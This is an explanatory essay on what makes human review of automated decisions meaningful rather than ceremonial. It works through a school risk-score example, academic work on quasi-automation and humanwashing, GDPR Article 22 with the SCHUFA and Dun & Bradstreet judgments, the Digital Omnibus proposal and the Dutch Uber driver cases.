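# Meaningful Human Review of Automated Decisions

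## What a human reviewer is for, and how review becomes ceremonial

Meaningful human review means that a person with the power to change an automated assessment of someone examines it before anyone acts on it. Banks use software to score loan applicants, recruiters to rank candidates, insurers to screen claims, hospitals to flag patients who may be getting worse, and welfare offices to select claimants for investigation. Many of these organisations then have a professional approve the result. An outsider can't tell whether that professional weighed the case and might have decided differently, or just added a signature that had no effect on the outcome.

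### From a person to an action

Suppose a secondary school uses software that estimates which pupils are likely to fail the year. A teacher finds a red flag beside a fifteen-year-old girl's name, a score of 82 out of 100, and a proposal to move her from the examination course to a basic one. Below the score is a button marked "approve". The girl missed three weeks of the autumn term to look after her brother while their mother was in hospital. Her tutor knows this, but the attendance register records only the absences.

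The school holds data about the girl, such as her marks, absences and late arrivals, and the software uses it to compute a score. This is profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Automated output is whatever such a system gives a person, whether a score, flag, ranking, recommendation or drafted text. Here it is the score, the flag and the proposed change of course. A screen shows the teacher some of that output, perhaps with some of the data behind it. The teacher approves, and the school office changes the timetable.

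The teacher's review can fail at every step. The register has no field for the reason for an absence, so the hospital stay never entered the data. The model may weigh absences heavily, and she may have no way to find that out. The screen may show the score without the attendance figures. She may have forty other flags to review. The office may go ahead whether or not she clicks, because it works from the software's list and nobody has told it to wait for her.

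The teacher has in front of her a representation of the pupil, meaning the data and outputs through which a system shows a person to a professional, as distinct from the person. In data protection terms, the school is the controller because it decides why and how to process the pupil's data. It is also the deployer, the corresponding term in the EU AI Act, because it uses an AI system under its own authority.

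How much a break in this chain matters depends on what the school wants the teacher for. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons why policymakers might require a "human in the loop", meaning a person inside an automated process. These include correcting errors and bias, taking over when the system breaks down, protecting the dignity of those affected, being accountable, and serving merely as proof that somebody has taken care. The paper observes that policymakers rarely state which reasons they have in mind, and that nobody can judge whether the person improves anything without knowing this. The teacher can correct the school's errors only if she can find out about the hospital, but she can be accountable in the thinnest sense just by giving her name.

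### Three conditions of a real review

To correct an automated decision, a reviewer needs the time and competence to form a judgement, access to the person beyond the data that represents them, and authority over the resulting action.

Access fails when the screen omits the facts that would change the reviewer's mind. These tend to be qualitative. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data and exclude qualitative data, and that this changes the nature of the decision itself. Whether the girl should stay on her course becomes a question of whether her record resembles those of pupils who failed. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that effective oversight requires an assessment at least partly independent of the system. Their test is whether the reviewer could, in principle, have formed the same judgement by other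 means. A radiologist who reads the mammogram and the patient's history alongside the software's marks passes this test, but a surgeon who perceives tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay does not. A teacher who has only the score can check that the proposed action follows from it, but to check that the score fits the girl, the teacher would have to ask the tutor or talk to the girl.

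Time is the easiest condition to measure. An employer that assigns 300 files to an eight-hour shift allows 96 seconds a file, even if the reviewer never takes a break. Opening the file, taking in the output, entering a decision and any reading of records or call to the person must all fit into that time. If she reviews one file in ten properly, at ten minutes each, those thirty files take five hours and the other 270 get 40 seconds each. Disagreeing with the output also uses up more of her time than agreeing, since an approval takes one click and a refusal may require reading the records, calling the person and writing a reason.

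Some real decision times are far shorter. *Liable, but Not in Control* (Wagner, 2019) cites a figure from Frontex, the EU border agency, that border guards have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. It also reports that Facebook content moderators typically had a few seconds per item. The Frontex figure is for ordinary checks of travellers, and Wagner plausibly infers that a guard would have no longer to assess a computer's suggestion.

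Reviewers can have enough time and still lack competence. The moderators Wagner describes were badly paid and seldom had legal or technical qualifications. Crootof and colleagues point out that organisations install these systems to improve on human performance, then rely on humans to catch the systems' mistakes. Training does not wholly remove this difficulty. Reviewers may also lose skill as the software takes over the routine cases they used to practise on.

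A reviewer has authority if her refusal stops or changes what happens next. She may be formally allowed to override the automated output, that is, to decide differently from it, but be blocked by the need for a supervisor's permission or deterred by a manager who counts overrides against her at her appraisal. In the extreme case, she has only a pseudo-option, which *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes as a control that only seems to influence the system. Its examples are a broken stop button and an environment that ignores the human's actions by default.

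Sterz and colleagues use a slightly different set of conditions. In their analysis, an effective overseer has causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control, and fitting intentions. Causal power is close to authority, and epistemic access covers both the facts of the case and the competence to interpret them. Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive, which a person monitoring a fleet of driverless vehicles may lose through boredom. Fitting intentions have no counterpart among the three conditions above. They matter in the case of the penalised override, where the reviewer has a working override button and knows the output is wrong, but has learned not to want to press it.

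Even a reviewer with the facts, the time and the authority may simply follow the machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. One definition that Sterz and colleagues quote describes people using the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The teacher may know about the hospital and approve anyway, assuming the software has allowed for it. Or she may never ask the tutor, because the red flag seemed conclusive. People also make the opposite mistake and override correct outputs, and experiments on human oversight have given mixed results.

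Human involvement is meaningful when someone with the information, competence, time and authority to change a decision reviews it before it takes effect. In ceremonial review, a named professional is formally responsible but cannot, or in practice does not, affect the outcome. A decision without meaningful human involvement is still solely automated, even if someone clicked to approve it. The person concerned may then have a right to human intervention, which means that a human reconsiders the decision on request. This is a different safeguard because it comes later and depends on the person knowing enough to ask.

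A compulsory sign-off makes the two kinds of review easy to confuse. The teacher is plainly part of the process because nothing happens until she clicks, and Baum and Laux call a human in this position a gate. But a person who must approve every case and does so without judgement oversees nothing. Baum and Laux contrast the gate with someone outside the process who watches it run by itself and is prepared to step in. That person intervenes in few decisions but may still give better protection than a gatekeeper who passes everything.

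### Wagner: liability without control

Wagner calls it "quasi-automation" when humans are included as a rubber stamp in an otherwise completely automated system. He develops the term from three cases: drivers of partly self-driving cars, Facebook's moderators, and border police who search air passengers.

In the border case, software combines airline booking records with other data, such as social media posts, and estimates how likely each passenger is to belong to a group of criminals. Officers choose the probability above which they will check someone. They may in theory ignore a suggestion, but Wagner argues that in practice they follow every lead, partly because each search also tests the system and the force needs the result to calibrate it. If the search is a mistake, the officer is personally liable, while no framework holds the software's developers accountable. Wagner's account rests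 largely on conversations with people who know these systems, so it is better evidence of how the arrangement works in outline than of how often officers refuse. That weakness is common in the field. Züger (2025), introducing research on automated credit lending, complains that the idea of a human in the loop is hardly ever based on a deeper empirical understanding of the people who do the job.

For the drivers, the problem is reaction time. Studies that Wagner cites found that a person needs around 10 seconds to regain basic control of a car from the automation and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. If an emergency leaves less time than that, the driver is useless as a safeguard, but their presence still reassures the public and provides someone to hold liable.

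From these cases Wagner draws seven criteria. The table sets them beside the three conditions.

| Criterion | What points to quasi-automation | Related condition |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The operator has little time for the task | Time and competence |
| Qualification | The operator has little qualification for the task | Time and competence |
| Liability | The operator bears heavy legal liability if the system fails | None |
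| Support | The operator gets little psychological or other help with demanding work | Time and competence |
| Adaptation | The operator must adapt to the system, which does not serve the operator | None directly |
| Information | The operator lacks information relevant to the decision | Access to the person |
| Agency | The operator lacks authority to change the decision, or very rarely disagrees | Authority over the action |

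Most of these are matters of degree, and Wagner sets no thresholds. A later editorial, *Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025), reduces the inquiry to what options, data and time the human has, and what oversight, accountability and liability attach to their decision.

Liability, the most original item on the list, is a warning sign because an organisation that blames a person with little control may be keeping her there to take the blame. Crootof and colleagues give the example of the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards. The notice showing which station controlled the steering was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but nobody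 responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences.

People in such positions seem to sense the mismatch. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a system whose operation ended in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link to the crash than those who had one. An organisation that relies on a reviewer's sense of responsibility to keep her careful may therefore weaken that sense if it gives her no meaningful choice.

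Wagner's agency criterion, that a reviewer should regularly change decisions, needs more caution. Organisations and courts may therefore look at the override rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer departs from the output. A very low rate is suspicious, but an accurate system would also produce one. If the software is wrong about 6 files in 300, a perfect reviewer and one who picks six files at random would both override 2 per cent of them. The rate is informative only when someone also knows how many outputs were wrong and which ones the reviewer changed.

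Wagner proposes extending the rules for fully automated systems to quasi-automated ones. A company could then no longer avoid those rules just by having a human involved, and would have a reason to give its reviewers enough time and training that the system no longer counts as quasi-automated.

### "Strange Loops": the appearance of a human decision

Wagner considers human review mainly from the reviewer's perspective, while Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, consider it from the perspective of the person affected by the decision. They distinguish between whether a human appears to be in the loop and whether one is. They count a human as in the loop only if she has meaningful influence over particular cases, which excludes someone who only wrote the software.

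A decision can appear to be made by a human or by a machine, and the appearance may or may not be accurate. It is accurate when a human visibly decides ("manifest humanity"), as in a traditional court, or when a machine visibly does ("full automation"), as in a lottery. In "faux automation", a process looks automatic but people do the work out of sight. Users of the expense-report app Expensify, for instance, learned that hired workers had been reading their receipts. In "skeuomorphic humanity", a human seems to be involved but has no influence. A skeuomorph is a design feature that survives from an older version of a thing after losing its function, like the shutter click of a phone camera. On this view, a reviewer who cannot change the outcome is also only decorative.

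Their example is a clerk at a vehicle-licensing office who turns an applicant away because his insurance card is on his phone and the rules require a paper copy. Her presence suggests that a good argument or an emotional appeal might persuade her, but she says she has no authority to override the rules. Nothing in the example requires a computer, and offices ran ceremonial reviews long before they had risk scores.

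The harm Brennan-Marquez and colleagues identify falls first on the applicant, who has no real opportunity to appeal and spends his effort persuading someone who cannot help him. It also harms the public, because people who believe that humans are deciding will not ask whether they want the decision automated at all. They accept that a human face can be worth keeping for its own sake, as when a doctor delivers a grave prognosis. A person can deliver a result kindly without having helped to reach it, as long as nobody mistakes that person for the decision-maker.

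Both papers simplify by sorting arrangements into kinds. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues acknowledge that a human may be more or less in the loop, and that an onlooker may correctly see that a human is present but misjudge what she does. That misjudgment is the more likely error in the school. The pupil's parents would be right that a teacher approved the change of course, but they might well assume, wrongly, that she had looked into the absences.

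### The incentive to claim a human in the loop

An organisation may have reasons not to correct that assumption. In *Humanwashing*, a title adapted from "greenwashing", Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) describe language that makes a system look as good as possible by mentioning a human in the loop without disclosing what the human does. They argue that part of the incentive comes from how lawmakers define the scope of their rules. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU's highest court interpreted in its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, left out systems in which a human played a role. A vague claim of human involvement may therefore keep a system outside the stricter rules, and it also reassures customers.

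Wilson and colleagues argue that firms have the motive and opportunity to add a reviewer in order to escape the rules. They infer the incentive from the scope of the rules and do not document firms that did this; they name field studies of reviewers' everyday work as the next step. Their practical advice does not depend on that evidence. They suggest that anyone who meets the phrase "human in the loop" ask whether it refers to training a system or to making decisions with it, and, if to decisions, what effect the human has and what work demonstrates that effect. The school in the example could answer from its own records if it kept track of how many flags each teacher received, how long she had for each, how many she rejected, and whether the office then left the timetable unchanged.

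## Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA credit-score judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about people that an organisation, such as a lender, hospital or school, bases "solely" on automated processing. It applies only if nobody with real influence over the decision examines the case before it takes effect. The organisation then needs a specific legal ground for deciding in this way, and it must normally let the person turn to a human afterwards. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, but the Court of Justice of the EU, the EU's highest court, first interpreted the article more than five years later, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Lawyers generally call this the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency involved.

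### What the article prohibits and permits

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions. The right applies when three conditions are all met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing (which includes profiling), and it has legal effects for the person or "similarly significantly affects" them.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court read the word broadly, relying on recital 71, part of the explanatory text that precedes the regulation's articles. Under that recital, a decision "may include a measure", and the examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. On this reading, a calculated probability can be a decision even before anyone has told the person yes or no.

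A decision has legal effects when it changes someone's rights, for instance by ending a contract or refusing a benefit. A decision can have a similarly significant effect without changing those rights. WP251, the guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in February 2018, lists decisions affecting access to credit, health services, employment and education as examples. The school's decision to move the fifteen-year-old from the examination course to a basic one would very probably have a similarly significant effect, because the basic course limits the qualifications she can leave with.

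The Court held that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a "right". An organisation can therefore infringe it even if the person concerned never invokes it. This matters for people who do not know that software decided their case.

Under the exceptions in Article 22(2), an organisation may take a solely automated decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person, or if the person has given explicit consent. An online lender would usually rely on the contract exception, while a tax authority that monitors fraud would need a law authorising the decision. Consent is a weak basis in a school or workplace because pupils and employees can rarely refuse freely.

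The word "necessary" has caused the most trouble. WP251 interprets it strictly, so an automated decision is not necessary if the controller could reach the same goal by an effective and less intrusive method. WP251 accepts that volume can make human handling impractical, as when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for a post and has to sift them before anyone reads one. Necessity is more doubtful for a lender that could afford to employ loan officers.

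Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to provide safeguards that include at least the rights to obtain human intervention from the controller, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, and the Court held that these include at least the same three rights. Recital 71 also lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards, but Article 22(3) does not. Lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

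Article 22(4) sets a stricter rule for special-category data, such as data about health, ethnic origin, religion or trade union membership. A solely automated decision may be based on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards. Hospitals normally process health data under Article 9(2)(h), which covers diagnosis and care but is not among the exceptions in Article 22(4). A hospital may therefore hold a patient's records lawfully and still have no right to let software alone decide her treatment based on them.

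Under recital 71, such measures "should not concern a child". The authorities did not treat this as an absolute ban, because Article 22 itself contains no such wording, but they advised controllers generally not to rely on the article's exceptions when the decision concerns a child. The school would need a good reason to depart from that advice.

### Involvement before the decision, intervention after it

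The legal effect of human review depends on whether it happens before or after the decision is issued. Suppose a bank's software proposes to refuse a loan. If an officer studies the application before any refusal goes out, and is free to grant the loan, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. If the software sends the refusal and an officer looks at the file only after the applicant complains, the decision was solely automated. The bank needed an exception under Article 22 to issue that refusal, and the officer's later review is one of the safeguards that come with the exception.

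The later review cannot make the earlier decision a human one. But an applicant who requests the review can add facts missing from the file, whereas the officer on Monday may have seen only the data the software used.

WP251 says that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. WP251 also tells controllers to record how far humans are involved, and at what stage, in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing.

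They also gave the opposite case. If software produces what amounts to a recommendation, and a person reviews it and considers other factors before making the final decision, the decision falls outside the article. For the teacher with the red flag, the mother's hospital stay would be such a factor, but the attendance figures would hardly count because the software has already used them.

WP251 is guidance that courts need not follow. It does not specify how long a review should take, although an officer with 40 seconds per file can hardly consider all the relevant data. It also describes a real reviewer without explaining how an outsider could distinguish one from someone who merely holds the same position in the organisation.

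### OQ and the score that SCHUFA called preparatory

In the SCHUFA case, any human involved in the decision worked for a different company from the one that ran the software. SCHUFA is a private company that gives its business customers information about consumers' creditworthiness. It calculates a score, which is the probability that a person will, for example, repay a loan. To do this, it places the person in a group of people with comparable characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did.

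A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the elements used in the calculation or their weights because it considered them trade secrets. It added that it only informed its customers, and that the customers made the actual contractual decisions.

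In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint in June 2020. She challenged the rejection in the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court doubted that SCHUFA fell outside Article 22, and in October 2021 it asked the Court of Justice whether the score was itself an automated decision. SCHUFA argued that the question no longer mattered because it had answered OQ's request and erased the score. The Court of Justice still answered the question on 7 December 2023.

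SCHUFA's position was that scoring is a preparatory act, because nobody loses a loan until a bank refuses it, and the bank is free to lend to someone with a bad score. On this view, any examination under Article 22 should start with the bank.

The Court of Justice of the EU held that all three conditions were met. "Decision" was broad enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness, and the calculation was automated profiling. On the effect, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. The score therefore affects the person significantly, even though another company refuses the loan. Under Article 22, the automated establishment of the score is itself an automated decision where the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate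 a contract with the person.

The Court then reasoned that if SCHUFA's score were treated as only preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have had to give OQ "meaningful information about the logic involved", because the GDPR attaches that duty to automated decisions and SCHUFA would have taken none. The bank might have owed her that information but would generally not have had it. The Court called this a lacuna in legal protection and a risk of circumventing Article 22.

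The ruling allowed credit scoring, but SCHUFA had to qualify for one of the three exceptions wherever its customers relied strongly on its scores. German law had a provision on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about it, partly because it regulated the use of a score and not its calculation. The Court of Justice set out what such a law must contain and left the Wiesbaden court to apply the test.

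If the score is the decision, the company that calculated it must provide human intervention. A SCHUFA employee can correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score, but the loan can only be granted by the bank's officer, who cannot see how the score was calculated. OQ would therefore need both of them. The judgment gives her a claim against SCHUFA but leaves open whether the bank's refusal is a second decision under Article 22, with its own right to human intervention.

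### How far the reasoning reaches

The Court located the decision at the credit agency, where no bank officer was present, and treated the "solely" condition as met almost without discussion. The officer's role matters instead to whether the score significantly affects the applicant. It does if she follows the score in almost all cases, but the score may be only one piece of information among several if she often departs from it. A court would therefore look for her independence in the pattern of outcomes.

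The Court's reasoning on "solely" is thin. Humans can contribute to profiling, so the fact that SCHUFA profiles people does not by itself show that its scoring is solely automated. The Court could skip this point because the Wiesbaden court's question already described the score as automated. An agency whose analysts adjust scores by hand would have a better argument that its scoring is not solely automated.

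The judgment can be read narrowly in other ways. The Court repeatedly tied its answer to "circumstances such as those at issue". It wrote about a score that plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit, about a third party, and about a contract. The finding that banks refuse in almost all cases came from the Wiesbaden court, and the Court of Justice did not test it. A scoring company can accept the judgment and still argue that its own customers weigh the score against income, collateral and an interview. On this reading, SCHUFA lost on a particular finding about German banks, and another company might win on other facts.

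The wider reading starts from the Court's aim of stopping organisations from escaping Article 22 by splitting one process into a calculation and a formality. That risk exists outside lending too, and it is nearly the same whether the two steps happen in separate companies or within one.

A rehabilitation clinic with fewer places than patients might have an outside company calculate, from each patient's records, the probability that the patient will benefit, and leave a doctor to decide whom to admit. If 500 patients a year score below the company's threshold and the doctor admits 10 of them, 98 per cent of the low scores end in refusal, which closely resembles the finding about the banks. If the doctor examines the patients and admits 150, the share falls to 70 per cent, and it is hard to argue that the score determines the outcome. The Court gave no figure for "strongly", so a clinic between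 these rates could not be sure whether the score counted as the decision. If it does count, Article 22(4) also applies because the data concern health, and the clinic and the company could not lawfully continue without explicit consent or a suitable law.

The 98 per cent figure needs the same caution as any override rate. The Court asked how much SCHUFA's score affected the applicant. It did not need to ask whether the banks were right to follow the scores, because an accurate score can affect her as much as a bad one. The test therefore shows who holds power over the decision, but not whether the person at the end of the process is doing her job well.

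The teacher's case also differs because a school that buys prediction software will often remain the only controller, with the supplier processing data on the school's instructions. No third party then receives a score from a separate controller, and the information gap is smaller because the school can require the supplier to explain the model. A lawyer for the school would argue that SCHUFA does not apply. The school would still have to meet the older WP251 test of whether the teacher has any actual influence on the result. If she approves every flag without looking, being the only controller does little to help the school.

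How SCHUFA applies to public authorities' selection tools is a separate question, because a caseworker often decides only whom to investigate and there may be no contract.

### Processes with more than one stage

Two years before the judgment, *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, 2021) described why Article 22 fits such arrangements badly. The paper examined processes that combine several automated and manual stages and identified five complications.

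A process can involve plenty of human judgement overall and still be fully automated for some people. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 job applications, software rejects 700, and recruiters carefully read the remaining 300. The firm can truthfully report that its recruiters make the hiring decisions, but no human was involved in rejecting the 700. Someone who assesses the process as a whole will find human involvement, even though most applicants' cases had none.

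It is also unclear whether the decision is the software's score, the cut-off that a manager chose last year, or the final letter. Binns and Veale further asked whether an effect must occur to be significant or whether the possibility is enough. For example, a fraud check might run on 100 customers and block one customer's account. If only effects that occur count, the firm cannot know in advance whose case falls under Article 22.

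Early automation can also rule out outcomes that a later human reviewer would have chosen. A recruiter who receives a ranked list of 20 names may genuinely review it, interviewing all 20 and choosing the last, but she cannot choose a candidate who was left off the list. Attention to the final step may therefore distract from the earlier processing that shaped it. Binns and Veale doubted that courts and regulators could derive clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic processes.

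SCHUFA partly resolves this, because a court may now treat an early stage as the decision if later stages depend strongly on it. The firm that rejected 700 applicants by software would have trouble calling that a preparatory act. The judgment helps less with the ranked list. A recruiter who departs freely from the order of the 20 names does not seem to draw strongly on the ranking, but the ranking alone ruled out everyone below the cutoff.

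### What a controller gains by claiming review

The rules for decisions based "solely" on automated processing differ so much from the rules for other decisions that a controller has good reason to care which apply.

| Duty or right | Solely automated decision | Decision with meaningful human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful, fair and accurate processing of the data | Applies | Applies |
| Access to one's own data | Applies | Applies |
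| Contract, authorising law or explicit consent under Article 22(2) | Required | Not required |
| Meaningful information about the logic and consequences | Required | Article 22 does not trigger it |
| Human intervention on request, with the right to respond and contest | Required, through Article 22(3) or the authorising law | No such right under Article 22 |
| Special limits for health and other sensitive data | Article 22(4) and Article 9 | Article 9 |

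When a competent officer has genuinely reviewed an applicant's case, the applicant loses the protection of Article 22. This is partly reasonable, because she needs a second human review less urgently than someone whom software turned down. But she may need an explanation just as much, since the officer may have misread the score or relied on a wrong entry, and Article 22 gives her no right to learn how the score was produced.

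The table also shows why controllers have the incentive that Wilson and colleagues describe. A controller that merely claims human review avoids both the need for an exception and the cost of handling objections. The applicant is poorly placed to contradict the claim because she knows only the outcome, while the controller knows how many files its employees handled and how often they disagreed with the automated result. A regulator can demand those records, since the GDPR's accountability principle requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that its processing is lawful, but the regulator first has to suspect that something is wrong.

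After SCHUFA, whether a company that sells credit scores is making automated decisions depends on how its customers use the scores, which it may be unable to see or control. The company therefore has a reason to obtain assurances from its customers that they do not rely strongly on the score. Applicants gain a real reviewer only if the banks change their practice, rather than just signing the assurance. Otherwise the review is still a formality, and applicants are even less likely to discover this because the assurance is in a contract between two companies.

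### Explanations: Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the Hamburg fine

In February 2025, the Court of Justice made the right to an explanation more concrete for people protected by Article 22, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. She asked how the assessment was made, and Dun & Bradstreet would not give her a sufficient answer.

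The Court held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible. An algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For instance, an applicant could learn that the operator would have accepted her if she had lived at her address for two years instead of four months.

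The Court connected this right to the safeguards in Article 22(3). A person who does not know what counted against her can hardly express a useful point of view or contest the outcome. If she can say only that she disagrees, the employee reconsidering the case can do little except look at the score again. An applicant who knows that her address counted against her can show that the entry is out of date.

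Dun & Bradstreet, like SCHUFA, invoked trade secrets. The Court held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a national court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides what must be disclosed. National law may not impose a general rule excluding access to trade secrets.

The Hamburg data protection commissioner applied these duties in 2025, when he fined a financial company 492,000 euros. The company's software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit standing, without human intervention. When the customers asked for reasons, the company did not adequately inform them. The fine was for this failure to explain, and did not establish that a lender may never refuse a card automatically. The case shows that a company can run into problems under Article 22 even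 when it doesn't claim that a human reviewed the decision. If the company had made that claim, the commissioner might have asked more about what its staff did than about how the software reached its decisions.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the first two paragraphs of Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists the proposal as COM(2025) 837. The new text would state when a controller may take solely automated decisions, instead of beginning with a person's right to be free of them. It would keep the same three grounds, but would add to the contract ground that a decision can be necessary even if a human could have taken it.

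The change to the opening makes little legal difference. SCHUFA had already established that solely automated decisions are forbidden unless an exception applies, and a rule that permits them only on the same three grounds has nearly the same effect. The change does weaken protection in doubtful cases, because a court will read a right more generously than a list of permissions. The Court gave Article 22 such a reading, based on its protective purpose, when it decided that a score could be a decision.

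The addition about contracts matters more in practice. The argument for it is that a strict reading of necessity would prevent lenders from ever using the contract exception, because a human could in principle decide almost any loan application. The exception would then serve no purpose. The Commission wanted to give firms certainty on this point, but it would still have expected a controller with several equally effective automated methods to choose the least intrusive one.

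Another argument for the change concerns ceremonial review. A lender that may automate openly has less reason to pretend that its staff make the decisions. It could remove the nominal reviewers and admit that software decides, and it would then owe every applicant an explanation and, on request, human intervention. Some applicants would be better off than they are now, when a nominal reviewer takes their case outside Article 22.

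The argument depends on the safeguards working. An applicant has to learn that software refused her, understand that she can object, and do so before the flat or the job has gone to somebody else. The people least able to do this are likely to include many whom the score misjudged. If a controller need not show why a human could not decide, it is also hard to think of an automated decision about a contract that would fail the necessity test. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the proposal would make it easier to automate decisions where this is now generally banned. EDRi, a European network of digital rights organisations, likewise describes the proposal in *The Digital Omnibus* as weakening one of the GDPR's key safeguards.

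The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion on the Digital Omnibus package in February 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, published by the IAPP, highlights their objection to a different proposal, which would narrow the definition of personal data. That change could also affect automated decisions, because Article 22 does not protect people whose data fall outside the definition.

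The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), sent to national delegations on 20 February, appeared to drop the Commission's changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). On 21 October the member states agreed their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the same day. White's account of that position and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* cover personal data, AI training, scientific research and breach reporting, but do not mention Article 22. This is consistent with the February deletion having survived, but it is weak evidence because summaries often leave out provisions of a legal text.

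The European Parliament has not yet adopted its own position. According to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and any of the three institutions could bring the Commission's wording back into the talks. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's bulletin of 24 November, states that the talks can begin only once Parliament has adopted its position. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects Parliament to do so in February 2027. As of December 2026, the Commission's version of Article 22 is still a proposal, and controllers have to comply with the current article as the Court interpreted it in SCHUFA.

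## Uber and Ola drivers: how a court tests a claimed human review

Uber told two Dutch courts, in much the same terms, that software flagged drivers for suspected fraud and employees then investigated and decided whether to close their accounts. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in March 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic, and it treated the decisions as solely automated. The court that decided SCHUFA eight months later did not have to determine whether a particular reviewer had really reviewed anything, so the Uber case is the better guide to how a court tests that claim.

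### What the software flagged and what Uber's staff did

The Court of Appeal gave three linked judgments on 4 April 2023. One concerned four drivers, three in the United Kingdom and one in Portugal, whose accounts Uber had deactivated (Lomas, 2023, *The Netherlands*). Another concerned six UK drivers who wanted access to their data from Uber, and the third concerned a similar claim by UK drivers against Ola, a ride-hailing company with an Indian parent. The non-profit Worker Info Exchange brought the appeal in support of the drivers, most of whom belonged to the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). The drivers sued in Amsterdam because the companies they dealt with, Uber BV and Ola Netherlands BV, are Dutch.

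Uber's software searched drivers' activity for signs of fraud. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), it detected irregular trips in one case, and in another the driver was accused of installing software to manipulate the app. Uber then notified each driver that he had broken its terms by committing fraud and that his account was closed, which ended his income from the platform.

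Uber said that people on its risk team for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, based in Krakow, reviewed each fraud signal before it sent a notice. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports Uber's account that the team investigated the facts, using internal protocols and its own knowledge and experience, and either confirmed the fraud or ruled it out. Two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account.

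The District Court accepted this explanation in 2021 and found meaningful human intervention. The procedure as described is good because the employees have a question to answer and the power to answer no, and a single dissent is enough to save the driver's account.

The protection a second employee adds depends on how the two work. Suppose each of them, judging alone, would recognise half of all false alarms. If they judge independently, a quarter of false alarms get past both. If the second employee goes along with the first one's finding of fraud, half get through, as with one reviewer. If both trust the software, all of them get through. Uber's description of its procedure fits all three cases equally well.

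The Court of Appeal found that Uber had not made clear the qualifications of the employees who carried out the review, a finding that Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023) emphasises. The court also took into account that these employees had no personal contact with the drivers, according to WageIndicator's summary of the judgment, *April 2023*. It concluded that the review was "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers.

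The two courts differed more over evidence than over law. Both asked whether the human involvement was meaningful, but the District Court accepted a coherent description of the procedure, while the Court of Appeal asked for facts about the people who carried it out in these cases. Uber lost because it did not show that the employees in Krakow had studied the trips carefully. They may have studied every one carefully, since the court did not establish what happened there. The drivers' union therefore overstated the finding when it later wrote that the court had found the review to be nothing more than a symbolic act.

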